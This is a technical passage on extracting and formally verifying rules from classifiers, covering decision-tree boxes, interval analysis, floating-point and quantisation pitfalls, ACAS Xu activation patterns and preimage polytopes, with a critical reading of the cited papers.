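For example, suppose three trees classify points in the unit square as "yes" or "no" by majority vote. The first votes "yes" if x ≥ 0.3, the second if y ≥ 0.5, and the third if x ≥ 0.6 or y ≥ 0.8. The thresholds cut the square into nine cells, and the table gives the number of "yes" votes in each.

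| | x < 0.3 | 0.3 ≤ x < 0.6 | x ≥ 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 0.8 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 ≤ y < 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| y < 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The six cells that get a "yes" make up 61% of the square. Three boxes cover them exactly: "x ≥ 0.6", "y ≥ 0.8", and "x ≥ 0.3 and y ≥ 0.5". The last box comes from the first two trees voting together and appears in no single tree. Widening also becomes exact, because the program can add whole cells instead of guessing a step size. From the input (0.45, 0.6), it reaches "x ≥ 0.3 and y ≥ 0.5" after four checks, one for each of the two other columns and two other rows.

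Once we replace each number by the interval it falls into, the classifier is discrete, and everything about prime implicants and covers applies to it. But ten features with 100 thresholds each make about 10^20 cells, too many to list in a table.

Izza and colleagues therefore have a logic solver check each step. They tested random forests of 100 trees on 38 datasets. Finding and widening a reason took 7.1 seconds on average over the datasets, and the averages for individual datasets ranged from 0.02 to 144 seconds. The method widened reasons on all but three datasets, which are artificial tasks with yes/no features. These features can't be widened because allowing the second value would free the feature altogether.

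But widening doesn't make a reason shorter. On a dataset of sonar echoes with 60 features, the average reason includes 36 of them. If each interval covered half of its feature's range, such a reason would cover one part in 69 billion of the input space. Izza and colleagues report how many intervals each widening added but not how much volume the widened reasons cover.

### Boxes under a slanted boundary

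If a classifier on the unit square outputs "yes" when x + y ≥ 1, its "yes" region is a triangle that fills half the square. No finite list of boxes covers this triangle exactly, but we can calculate how closely k boxes can approximate it.

A box lies inside the region exactly when its lower left corner does, since every other point of the box has a larger x + y. We can therefore extend the box to the top and right edges of the square and slide its corner down to the line x + y = 1 without leaving the region, and both changes can only add area. So we only need to consider boxes of the form "x ≥ a and y ≥ 1 − a", and the union of k of them is a staircase.

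Let the corners have x-values a₁ < a₂ < … < aₖ. The staircase misses k + 1 right-angled triangles along the line, with widths a₁, a₂ − a₁, …, 1 − aₖ, which add up to 1. Each triangle is as tall as it is wide, so a triangle of width d has area d²/2. Because the total width is fixed, the sum of the squares is smallest when every width is 1/(k + 1). The missed area is then (k + 1) × ½ × 1/(k + 1)² = 1/(2(k + 1)). The whole region has area ½, so the staircase misses at least 1/(k + 1) of it and covers at most k/(k + 1).

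The single inequality x + y ≥ 1 describes the region exactly, which is the argument for using polytopes. One box covers at most half the region, nine cover 90%, and covering 99% takes 99 boxes. Each further digit of accuracy takes about ten times as many boxes.

The count grows much faster with more features. Suppose n features each lie between 0 and 1, and the answer is "yes" when their sum is at least n/2, which is again half of all inputs. The part of this region where the sum exceeds n/2 by at most s is a thin layer with a volume of about s × f, where f is between 0.4 and 1 for up to ten features. Any point that a box contributes to this layer lies above the box's lowest corner by amounts that add up to at most s, so each box covers a volume of at most sⁿ/n! in the layer. If the boxes may miss a volume of at most ε, they must cover at least s × f − ε of the layer, which takes at least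 n!(s × f − ε)/sⁿ boxes. For up to ten features, this lower bound is largest when s is between two and three times ε, and it then grows like (1/ε)^(n−1).

| Features | Fewest boxes for 99% of the region (lower limit) | Inequalities for all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99 | 1 |
| 3 | about 15,000 | 1 |
| 4 | about 4 million | 1 |
| 5 | about 1.2 billion | 1 |
| 10 | more than 10^22 | 1 |

For two features, the argument gives 99, the same number as the staircase. The exponent n − 1 is also the right one for any fixed number of features. With three features, for example, we can divide the ranges of two of them into 200 steps each and put one box in each of the 40,000 columns, which is enough for 99%.

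These figures assume that every feature counts equally, as in the majority function. When one feature dominates, the boundary is almost parallel to a side of the boxes, so a few boxes cover most of the region. The region x + 0.1y ≥ 0.55 also fills half the square, but one box covers 90% of that region and ten cover 99%. Some trained networks may therefore have short box descriptions, at least where few features matter.

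We could also train a decision tree to imitate the slanted classifier. A list of boxes would describe the tree exactly, but not the original classifier, because their outputs would differ in the small triangles along the line.

### Proving that a box is safe

Checking a box for a single linear unit takes one calculation, at the box's worst corner. A network with hidden layers takes more work. Thrun's 1995 method, described earlier, checks a box in such a network by shrinking an interval of possible values at each unit. *Rule Extraction using Artificial Neural Networks* (2010) calls this method validity interval analysis.

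A small network shows what this adds to ordinary interval arithmetic. It has two hidden units, p = x + y and q = x − y + 1. Both are nonnegative on the unit square, so a ReLU leaves them unchanged. The network answers "yes" when p ≥ q, which is equivalent to y ≥ 0.5. We want to prove the rule "if y ≥ 0.6, the answer is yes".

For x from 0 to 1 and y from 0.6 to 1, interval arithmetic gives p between 0.6 and 2 and q between 0 and 1.4. These intervals overlap, so they don't prove that p ≥ q. Validity interval analysis then assumes that the answer is "no", so that p < q. Under this assumption, p can't exceed 1.4, the highest value of q, and q can't be below 0.6, the lowest value of p. Linear programming uses these new limits to narrow the ranges of x and y. For example, x + y ≤ 1.4 and y ≥ 0.6 together force x ≤ 0.8. The smaller input ranges then narrow the ranges of p and q again.

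| | x | y | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.6 to 2 | 0 to 1.4 |
| After one round | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.8 to 1.4 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| After two rounds | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 1.0 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.0 |

After two rounds p is at least 1 and q at most 1, so p < q is impossible and the rule holds.

The rule "if y ≥ 0.5, the answer is yes" is also true, but the method can't prove it. After the first trimming, both p and q range from 0.5 to 1.5, and further rounds change nothing. The method treats p and q as independent, although both depend on the same x and y. In effect, it encloses each layer's possible values in a box, which fits slanted relations between those values as badly as a box of inputs fits a slanted boundary. Many later verifiers pass formulas written in terms of the inputs from layer to layer, and for this network they would immediately derive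 p − q = 2y − 1.

### The program that runs

All of these proofs concern real numbers with unlimited digits, but computers calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and are rounded after every operation. In the common double-precision format, the representable numbers near 10^16 are 2 apart, so adding 1 to 10^16 gives 10^16 again. A program that calculates 10^16 + 1 − 10^16 from left to right therefore gets 0, but it gets 1 if it calculates 10^16 − 10^16 + 1. If a classifier outputs "yes" when this sum is at least 1, it provably outputs "yes" over the real numbers, but the program may output "no" because of rounding.

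Users often cannot control the order of the additions. Graphics processors split a long sum into parts and add them in parallel, and the split depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) therefore distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network computed in exact real arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for every output the deployed program can produce.

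They prove that interval arithmetic with careful rounding has the first property but can lack the second. If the machine always adds in one known order and the verifier uses the same order, the bounds also hold for the program. If the machine may add in any order, the verifier can choose an order whose bounds miss a possible output. One of their test sums adds 1 512 times, then adds 2^53 and subtracts it. Adding from left to right gives 512. If the machine adds 2^53 first, each later 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. A verifier working from left to right gets an interval near 512 that doesn't contain 0.

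Szász and colleagues hid such sums in a network for handwritten digits, so that an unusual result switches the network to wrong answers and lowers its accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%. On the same graphics processor with the same library, one of these networks kept its normal accuracy when it received images in batches of ten but switched to wrong answers when it received them one at a time.

Szász and colleagues then ran eight well-known verifiers on these networks. All eight missed both the network whose behaviour changes between 32-bit and 64-bit precision and the one containing the sum with 2^53. All eight caught the easiest ordering trick, and four caught one of medium difficulty, which the researchers attribute to luck. None of the environments they tried triggered the hardest trick, so the verifiers' failure to catch it concerns behaviour that is possible on some machine but was not observed.

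Someone deliberately gave these networks enormous weights. Ordinary trained networks have much smaller rounding errors, but Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, violated verified guarantees without changing the weights. They trained networks on handwritten digits and small photographs and used a verifier that should settle every question exactly. First they dimmed an image until the verifier could only just certify that no small change would alter its classification. Next they used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering it. Finally they added random noise of about two ten-millionths per pixel until the running program misclassified the image. They found such images for each of five standard ways of computing the network's convolutions, but had to search separately for each.

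For a list of boxes, the danger from rounding in an ordinary network lies close to the decision boundary, and a safety margin removes it. Adding n numbers in any order gives a rounding error of at most about (n − 1) × u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 1.1 × 10^−16 in double precision and 6 × 10^−8 in single precision. A unit that adds 1,000 numbers in single precision, with absolute values summing to 10, can therefore be off by at most about 0.0006. If the verifier carries these errors through all the layers and proves that the winning score leads by more than their combined effect, the program gives the same answer. For 10^16 + 1 − 10^16 in double precision, the error bound is about 4, which is larger than the result itself, so the verifier could not prove such a lead.

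The margin makes each box slightly smaller, and the limits become loose in wide or deep networks. Jia and Rinard report that some verifiers already track rounding this way for plain sums, but they leave open whether it works well for faster convolution methods, which rearrange the arithmetic.

The alternative is to analyse the program's own code, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that general software verifiers can do this in principle but scale poorly to large networks, so engineers rely on real-number models or testing instead. Rounding is mostly not a problem for decision trees, because a single tree only compares stored numbers with stored thresholds, and a forest that counts votes adds only small whole numbers, which needs no rounding.

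### Networks with few bits

Many devices run quantised networks, which replace floating-point numbers with whole numbers of a few bits. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) reports that Tesla designed its Autopilot Hardware 3.0 for 8-bit networks. Sums of whole numbers don't depend on the order of addition as long as they don't overflow, so quantisation removes the ordering problem. But a proof about the original network doesn't carry over to the quantised one, just as it didn't with the rounded weights of the compiled units.

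More bits don't always help either. For example, suppose a unit with two yes/no features answers "yes" when 0.40a − 0.35b > 0. The rule "if a and b are both on, the answer is yes" is true because 0.40 is larger than 0.35. We then round both weights to the nearest multiple of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on.

| Bits after the point | 0.40 becomes | 0.35 becomes | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
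| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | yes |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 | no |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.375 | no |
| 5 | 0.40625 | 0.34375 | yes |

With five or more bits, the rounding is always fine enough to keep the weights distinct. In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner show that a network can also lose and regain robustness to small input changes as the number of bits rises. They found this in networks from practice as well as in a constructed one. The guarantee therefore requires checking the network at the precision at which it will run.

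Henzinger and colleagues also prove that this check can be harder for quantised networks than for real-valued ones. Finding a counterexample to a rule about a real-valued ReLU network is NP-complete, which matches Wurm's result that proving the rule is co-NP-complete. For quantised networks, the task is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and most computer scientists think it is larger than NP.

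Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, show that the extra difficulty arises only when the rule may refer to individual bits of the numbers and the number of bits is given as part of the problem. Specifying a million bits takes only seven digits, so a short problem can involve extremely long calculations. If the network is already quantised, the task is NP-complete even for rules about bits. For rules made of linear inequalities, which include all boxes, it is NP-complete in every case they consider. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect box rules to be harder to check on an 8-bit network than on a real-valued one.

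Such networks were nevertheless hard for solvers in 2020. Rounding turns the sloping part of a ReLU into many small flat steps, and linear programming loses its advantage, so verifiers describe the network bit by bit and pass it to a logic solver. Henzinger and colleagues fixed every value they could determine in advance, gave each variable only as many bits as it needed, and removed redundant bits. Together, these changes made the checks up to a thousand times faster than earlier tools.

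Quantised inputs also make exact lists of boxes finite again, since each feature has only finitely many values. If x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 255, the region x + y ≥ 255 has an exact cover of 256 boxes. All of them are needed, because each pair that adds up to exactly 255 belongs only to the box with that pair as its lowest corner. With three such features and a threshold of 382, about half the maximum sum, the same argument gives 49,152 boxes. With one-bit features and a threshold of about half the maximum sum, it gives the cover of the majority function.

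## A collision-avoidance network described by activation patterns

Boxes fit slanted boundaries badly, but the units of a ReLU network already divide the input space along such boundaries into pieces on which the network is linear. An activation pattern, which records some units as on and others as off, selects one or more of these pieces. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) used these patterns as the terms of a description. For a network that keeps drones from colliding, they tried to prove that every input matching a pattern makes the network act the given way.

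### The network and its advisories

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, one of a family that the US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing. It takes sensor data about the drone and a nearby intruder and advises the drone whether to turn. The version that Gopinath and colleagues studied uses 45 neural networks. The previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which network to use. That network then reads five real numbers:

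- the distance to the intruder, in feet
- the direction of the intruder, as an angle from the drone's heading
- the intruder's heading, as an angle from the drone's heading
- the drone's speed
- the intruder's speed

The network scores each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. It chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Gopinath and colleagues chose one of the 45 networks, which has six hidden layers of 50 units each, and used 384,221 inputs with known advisories.

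### Why a pattern gives a convex region

Fixing a first-layer unit as on or off puts one linear inequality on the input, because the unit's weighted sum must be above zero if it is on and at most zero if it is off. Once every first-layer unit is fixed, each outputs either its weighted sum or zero, so the sums in the second layer are also linear in the original inputs. Fixing a second-layer unit therefore adds another linear inequality, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer.

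A pattern that fixes every unit up to some layer is equivalent to a list of linear inequalities, one per unit. The inputs that satisfy them all form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Everything the network computes up to that layer is linear on this region. If the pattern fixes all the hidden layers, the scores are linear too, and requiring "clear of conflict" to have the lowest score adds four more inequalities. Every input therefore lies in a convex region where the network provably gives the same answer, though the region may be tiny.

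The paper's example has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden layers with two units each. If we call the units p, q, r and s, they compute the following, with any negative result replaced by zero:

- p = x1 − x2
- q = x1 + x2
- r = 0.5p − 0.2q
- s = −0.5p + 0.1q

The scores for classes 1 and 2 are r − s and s − r, and here the network chooses the class with the higher score. Suppose p is on and q is off, so that x1 − x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Since q outputs zero, r is 0.5(x1 − x2), which is positive, and s is off. The pattern "p on, q off" therefore guarantees class 1 throughout the region defined by those two inequalities.

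The example is small enough to work out the whole decision region as well. Since r is on only when p exceeds 0.4q, and s is on only when p is below 0.2q, r and s are never on together. The network therefore answers "class 1" exactly when r is on. When q is on, r is on exactly when 3x1 > 7x2. On the square where both inputs run from −1 to 1, the pattern "p on, q off" covers 58% of the class 1 region and "p on, q on, r on" covers the rest, so the two patterns form an exact cover.

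### Prime implicants made of units

An activation pattern that guarantees an answer is an implicant whose conditions are on units instead of input features. Gopinath and colleagues call the pattern minimal if dropping any condition removes the guarantee, as in a prime implicant. The pattern in the example needs both conditions. "p on" alone is not enough because (4, 3) gets class 2, and "q off" alone is not enough because the scores tie at (−1, 0).

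The search for minimal patterns resembles Ignatiev and colleagues' search for sufficient reasons, but starts from the states of all units on one input. The program frees whole layers first, beginning with the last, until the guarantee fails. It then restores the layer that caused the failure and tries to free that layer's units one at a time. For the aircraft network this takes at most about 56 solver calls, far fewer than testing 300 units individually. Earlier layers stay fixed, because freeing a unit there could make the region non-convex. The result is therefore minimal only among patterns that fix every unit feeding into the ones they mention.

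A pattern can also fix units in a single layer and leave all earlier ones free. Its region is the union of the regions for every combination of earlier states. In the example, "r on" is a layer pattern that combines the two regions of the exact cover. A pattern at layer 5 of the aircraft network has 200 units in the layers before it, so a few conditions can describe the union of an enormous number of convex pieces.

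The length of an activation pattern doesn't indicate how much it covers. A condition on a hidden unit might hold for nearly all inputs or for none, whereas each condition on a yes/no feature halves a term's coverage.

### What the solver proved

To find layer patterns, Gopinath and colleagues recorded the state of each unit in a layer for every input and trained a decision tree to predict the advisory from these states. Each path through the tree that led to only one advisory became a candidate pattern. This took about 45 seconds per layer.

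The pattern counts in their table add up to 44,971. They give the total as 25, but that is the number of rows, one for each combination of five layers and five advisories. At layer 4, for example, they found the following:

| Advisory | Patterns | Inputs included | Average per pattern | Largest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 1,554 | 208,136 | 134 | 25,489 |
| Weak left | 1,185 | 7,338 | 6 | 732 |
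| Weak right | 1,272 | 7,436 | 6 | 745 |
| Strong left | 2,322 | 22,880 | 10 | 1,424 |
| Strong right | 2,156 | 24,565 | 11 | 2,138 |

These 8,489 patterns include 70% of the data, but the solver had not checked them, so they are only candidates. The turn advisories, where a mistake matters most, are split into thousands of patterns with a few inputs each.

The paper describes verifying one layer pattern, for "clear of conflict" at layer 5. The pattern holds for 109,417 inputs, or 28% of the data (the table has 109,147, probably because two digits were swapped). The solver could not prove the pattern as it stood, so Gopinath and colleagues strengthened it, and the proof then took five minutes.

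The method can strengthen a pattern in two ways. The first adds every unit in the layer that has the same state on all the inputs the pattern includes, which loses none of those inputs. The second fixes the whole layer to match a single input, which may lose almost all of them. The paper mentions two strengthening steps in one place and 48 fixed units in another. It doesn't report how many inputs the proven version includes, so the 28% is only an upper limit on what the proof covers.

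Adding the states of all earlier units to the layer-5 pattern splits it into convex input regions. The solver proved 3,600 of these regions at about a minute each, or some 60 hours in total. These 3,600 regions contain 5,532 known inputs, an average of about 1.5 per region. That is 5% of the inputs in the original pattern and 1.4% of the whole dataset.

The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose the 5,532 inputs. Two of their other proofs used 5,276 and 256 inputs, which add up to 5,532, so the regions probably came from those proofs. If so, they cluster in the parts of the input space that those proofs concern, and the 1.4% isn't a sample of the whole space.

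### A property proved in parts

The other proofs concern properties that earlier researchers had wanted to verify. Each property requires the network to output "clear of conflict" throughout some part of the input space. The verifier was Reluplex, an early solver for ReLU networks.

The solver proved the first statement in two steps. It showed that every input in the stated region satisfies the strengthened layer-5 pattern, and that every input satisfying that pattern gets "clear of conflict". The two steps took seven minutes in total, compared with 31 minutes for a direct proof.

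The second statement covers a much larger region. It applies at any speed and at distances from 12,000 to 62,000 feet, as long as the intruder is not ahead of the drone and is flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. Reluplex had not finished a direct proof after 12 hours. The layer-5 pattern included only 5,276 of the 7,618 known inputs in this region, so it could not be used as an intermediate step in a proof for the whole region.

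Gopinath and colleagues therefore split the problem. For each of the 5,276 inputs, they fixed the states of all units up to layer 5 and used the solver to prove the answer for the part of the region with those states. With 250 of the 300 units fixed, each check was easy, and running them in parallel took an hour. They then found a box inside each of these parts, divided the area outside the boxes into pieces and checked those in parallel too. The slowest piece took 2 hours and 10 minutes. A third statement took five hours to check directly. With the split, the first stage took six minutes, and no piece in the second took more than an hour and a half.

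These times understate the total work because they cover only the longest of many parallel jobs, and the paper doesn't give the total. The paper also doesn't test how much the patterns helped compared with just cutting the region into small pieces. Later verifiers handle larger networks than Reluplex could, so the 12-hour limit reflects the tools of the time as much as the difficulty of the statement.

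### The boxes that experts confirmed

A region that fixes 250 units is defined by 250 inequalities in five variables, which are hard to read even if many are redundant. Gopinath and colleagues therefore used linear programming to find a box inside each region. They showed some of the results to experts on the system, who confirmed that they were valid and new.

The first published box has these limits, and its advisory is "clear of conflict":

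| Input | Limits |
|---|---|
| Distance | 31,900 to 37,976 feet |
| Direction of intruder | 1.684 to 2.5133 radians |
| Heading of intruder | −2.83 radians |
| Drone's speed | 414.3 to 506.86 |
| Intruder's speed | 300 |

The box describes an intruder six or seven miles away, behind the drone's wing, and flying in nearly the opposite direction. The aircraft are moving apart, so it makes sense that the drone doesn't need to turn. This is the most readable statement in the paper, but it fixes the heading and the intruder's speed at single values, so the box has no volume in five dimensions.

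The second box has the same problem, since it fixes the distance at 499 feet. Its printed limits for the intruder's direction are also reversed, so no number satisfies them. Of twenty more boxes in the appendix, only two have any volume. If distances range up to 60,760 feet and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second, each of those two covers about a millionth of the input space. Even 3,600 boxes of that size would cover less than half a percent of it.

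The method itself makes the boxes flat. It never extends a box beyond the known inputs in its region, so if those inputs all have the same intruder speed, the box contains only that speed. It also maximises the sum of the side lengths instead of the volume, so shrinking one side to zero reduces the sum only a little if another side gets longer. The convex regions around the boxes can have volume, and a different method might have found boxes that do too.

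The two boxes that experts confirmed may also lack a proof. Gopinath and colleagues computed boxes for the 3,600 proven regions and for some patterns that the solver couldn't settle within 12 hours. They don't say which group the two examples came from. The second appears to come from an unproven pattern, because its advisory is "strong left" and the advisory for all the proven regions is "clear of conflict". The experts' agreement is evidence that the advisory is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the network gives it everywhere in the box.

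Another example from the paper fixes some inputs and leaves the others free, as an ordinary sufficient reason does. If the intruder is 48,608 feet away, directly behind the drone and at a heading of −2.83, neither aircraft's speed affects whether the input satisfies a certain "clear of conflict" pattern at layer 2. The experts confirmed this example too. The description is easy to understand, but the region it covers has no volume because three inputs are fixed to single values.

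### Patterns that include unseen images

Gopinath and colleagues mostly used patterns to analyse a network that already had stated requirements. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) proposed using the patterns themselves as requirements. Engineers usually verify that a network's answer stays the same within a small distance of a known image, but a new image of the same digit can be further than that from every known image. In Geng and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, no test image was within that distance of any training image.

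The method makes one pattern per digit. It fixes a unit as on if at least a chosen share of that digit's training images turn it on, and as off if at least that share leave it off. All other units remain free. Lowering the required share makes more units qualify, so the pattern becomes longer and fewer images satisfy it. The table totals the results over the ten digits and 10,000 test images.

| Required share of training images | Test images that satisfy their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image satisfying another digit's pattern |
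|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.5% | 208 |
| 99% | 78.2% | 24 |
| 95% | 29.2% | 1 |
| 90% | 7.8% | 0 |

The paper reports that a verifiable pattern can cover up to 84% of test images. Coverage exceeds 84% for every digit at the 100% setting, but at the 99% setting only the digit 1 reaches it, with 959 of its 1,135 images covered. These counts also don't show which patterns a verifier could prove.

*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies a digit classifier with 1,024 hidden units. It reports results only for 0, 1 and 4, because verification failed or timed out on the patterns for the other digits. For each of the three, the researchers tried leaving one unit after another unconstrained, and kept each change if the verifier could still prove the guarantee.

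| Digit | Conditions before | Conditions after | Test images of that digit before | Test images of that digit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 | 480 | 80.5% | 98.8% |
| 1 | 745 | 491 | 85.1% | 98.6% |
| 4 | 712 | 506 | 80.2% | 97.5% |

One term for each digit thus covers nearly all of its real images, which no list of boxes or pixels in the earlier cases came close to doing. Together the three patterns cover about 30% of the test set. The paper accepts a pattern if the answer is proved to hold either for every input that satisfies it or, in a much weaker version, only for such inputs within a set distance of a reference image. It doesn't state which version applies to these digits.

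The patterns are also still hundreds of conditions long. Geng and colleagues define a minimal pattern as the one with the fewest conditions, but freeing units one by one doesn't necessarily find it, just as freeing features one by one doesn't necessarily find the smallest set of features. They also kept a unit whenever its check took more than ten minutes, so some of the remaining conditions may be unnecessary. A faster version, which frees random groups of units, needed about 30 checks instead of more than 700 but left between 532 and 562 conditions.

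Shortening the digit patterns made their regions an estimated 10^8 times larger in volume. Because an image has 784 pixels, this is equivalent to making each side of a 784-dimensional box only about 2.4% longer. The gain in test images covered is better evidence that the shorter patterns are more useful.

Geng and colleagues also measured coverage on ACAS Xu, over all inputs in a slice of the input space representing a head-on encounter. A single pattern covered 26% of the "weak left" region, and 32% after they freed some units. The neighbourhoods of three known inputs covered 4%. This is encouraging because "weak left" was one of the most fragmented advisories in 2019. But a slice fixes some of the inputs, so these percentages don't apply to the full five-dimensional input space.

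Geng and colleagues could estimate patterns for VGG-19, a much larger image network, but could not verify them. The estimated patterns included between 23% and 87% of test images, depending on the class and the method.

### From on and off to thresholds

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) turned the 2019 method into a tool that anyone can run. The tool still learns decision trees from unit values and sends the best rules to a verifier, but a condition can now compare a unit's value with any threshold, not only zero. Since 2019, researchers have used such rules to repair networks, find gaps in test suites and flag probably wrong outputs as a network runs.

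The verifier now considers only inputs in which each pixel's value falls within the range found at that pixel in the images supporting the rule. It limits the values in the rule's layer in the same way. If the proof fails, the tool shrinks these ranges until it succeeds, down to a single image if necessary. A proof from Prophecy therefore covers fewer inputs than the rule does.

One rule about the digit 5 passed on the first attempt, in 15 seconds. On test data it recognised 78% of the relevant images and made no mistakes. But its conditions apply to a layer of ten units, and the network has ten possible answers, so they appear to be limits on the final scores. The rule requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and caps the scores for eight of the other nine digits below that. These conditions already guarantee that 5 beats those eight digits, so the only thing left to prove is that it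 beats 9, whose cap is 2,664. The 2019 paper had warned that patterns too close to the output are uninteresting because they come near to restating the result.

A rule for the digit 2, based on an earlier layer with 32 units, was harder to verify. Within 20 minutes, the verifier ruled out six of the nine other digits and timed out on the remaining three. The rule applied to only 18% of the relevant test images.

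### Can anyone read a rule about hidden units?

In the two-input example, the single condition "r on" provably describes the class 1 region exactly. But it doesn't show which values of x1 and x2 fall in that region, because r is the unit that determines the class. A list of conditions on hidden units can be made shorter by choosing units that compute more of the decision, so its length is a poor measure of how much a person can learn from it. Length is a better measure for conditions on input features.

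To make such a rule readable, someone has to find out what its units respond to. Gopinath and colleagues sampled images from inside the regions, and a developer can look for what these have in common. The images from an input region looked alike, while those from a layer pattern showed the same digit written in different ways. Geng and colleagues used heat maps to show which parts of an image the selected units depend on, and left interpreting single units to future work. Such pictures can suggest what a unit means, but the proof doesn't cover that interpretation.

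Another approach is to learn rules for features that people already have words for, instead of for the network's answers. Gopinath and colleagues list this among the uses of Prophecy. This approach requires examples labelled with those features. A verifier also can't prove the link between a unit and a visible feature unless someone can define the feature mathematically.

Rules about hidden units can also fit the training data by chance. Prophecy's largest test used CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to tell cars from trucks. The rules were meant to predict when CLIP would be right. One rule has six conditions, the first being that unit 139445 is above −1.788. It was always correct on the training images but only 67% of the time on the test images. The reported percentages imply that CLIP classified about 100 of the 149 test images correctly, which is also 67%, so the rule did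 no better than always predicting that CLIP would be right. The tool had searched 263,168 unit values for differences among roughly 350 training images, and with that many values, some will separate the images CLIP got right from those it got wrong by chance.

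## Regions with slanted sides: polytopes and free-form constraints

Activation patterns follow slanted boundaries, but their conditions refer to hidden units. Preimage approximation keeps the slanted sides and states every condition in terms of the inputs. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, build an inner bound on a decision region from polytopes that don't overlap, each defined by linear inequalities such as 2x + y ≥ 2. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, improved the method and extended it to outer bounds. Both versions work inside a box of inputs that the user chooses.

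### From a network to a few inequalities

Suppose a network answers "yes" when the score for "yes" is at least the score for "no". The difference between the scores, called the margin, is not a linear function of the inputs because the ReLU units switch on and off. The method therefore bounds each unit's output between two straight lines.

The method first computes a range, from l to u, for each unit's weighted sum z over the whole box. If the range doesn't cross zero, the unit is always on or always off and needs no approximation. Otherwise its output is at least αz, for any α from 0 to 1, and at most the straight line that rises from 0 at z = l to u at z = u. Substituting these lines from the last layer back to the first gives two linear functions of the inputs that bound the margin from below and above. The inputs where the lower function is at least zero must get the answer "yes", so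 they form an inner bound. The inputs where the upper function is negative can't get "yes", so the remaining inputs form an outer bound. A network with several answers needs one such inequality for each rival answer.

For example, suppose a network on the unit square has one hidden unit, p = max(x − y, 0), and answers "yes" when p + x + 2y ≥ 2, which holds exactly when 2x + y ≥ 2 or x + 2y ≥ 2. The "yes" region fills a third of the square. It has a dent at (⅔, ⅔), so no single polytope describes it exactly.

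Over the square, x − y ranges from −1 to 1. With α = 0, the lower line gives x + 2y ≥ 2, a triangle that covers a quarter of the square, or three quarters of the region. With α = 1, it gives the mirror image, 2x + y ≥ 2, and values of α in between cover less. The upper line, (x − y + 1)/2, gives the outer bound x + y ≥ 1, which has half the area of the square, or one and a half times the area of the region.

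To improve the bounds, we can cut the box in two and repeat the calculation on each half. Cutting at x = ½ narrows the range of x − y in each half and lets us choose a different α for each. The best inner bound is then x + 2y ≥ 2 on the left and 2x + y ≥ 2 on the right. Alternatively, we can split on the state of the unit, which puts the cut along the line x = y. Then p equals x − y where x ≥ y and zero where x < y, so it needs no approximation, and the two polytopes "x ≥ y and 2x + y ≥ 2" and "x < y and x + 2y ≥ 2" describe the region exactly.

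| | Inner bound, share of the region | Outer bound, relative to the region |
|---|---|---|
| No cut | 75% | 150% |
| Cut at x = ½ | 94% | 133% |
| Split on the unit | 100% | 100% |

For a unit in a later layer, the boundary between on and off is usually bent, so PREMAP replaces it with a straight cut based on linear bounds for that unit's sum. Zhang and colleagues write that any straight cut between the lower and upper bounds works. Such a cut keeps the polytopes from overlapping, but the unit may be off at some points on the "on" side, so the inequalities calculated for that side can be wrong. An inner bound is safe if the "on" piece includes only points where the lower bound is positive and the "off" piece includes only points where the upper bound is negative, which leaves the strip between them undecided.

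### Where to cut

In each round, the program splits the piece with the largest estimated gap between the bound and the region, then recalculates the bound on each half. We can stop it after any round and still have a valid bound.

For cuts on inputs, the program tries halving the piece along each input and keeps the best cut. The 2023 version chose the cut whose two polytopes had the largest total volume, but early in a run the polytopes are often empty, so every cut scores zero. PREMAP instead scores cuts by how close sampled points come to satisfying the inequalities. On three control tasks, this reduced the number of polytopes in inner bounds by 44% on average and halved the running time. For splits on units, the program prefers a unit that is on for about half the sampled points.

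The program also adjusts the values of α to enlarge the inner polytopes or shrink the outer ones. PREMAP adds an adjustable multiplier for each split unit. In the earlier version, splitting a unit removed only the error from that unit's own lines. The multipliers also let the program use the unit's state, on or off, to tighten the bound for the whole network.

### Polytopes, coverage and time

Zhang and colleagues tested PREMAP on five tasks with few inputs. The parking network classifies points by which quarter of a square they lie in. VCAS is a collision-avoidance system that advises aircraft to climb or descend, and its row gives averages over nine networks. The other three networks balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft and guide an aircraft into formation, and their rows give results for the largest box tested.

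| Task | Inputs that vary | Hidden units | Inner bound: polytopes | Coverage | Seconds | Outer bound: polytopes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 2 | 20 | 4 | 94.5% | 1.1 | 4 | 1.1 |
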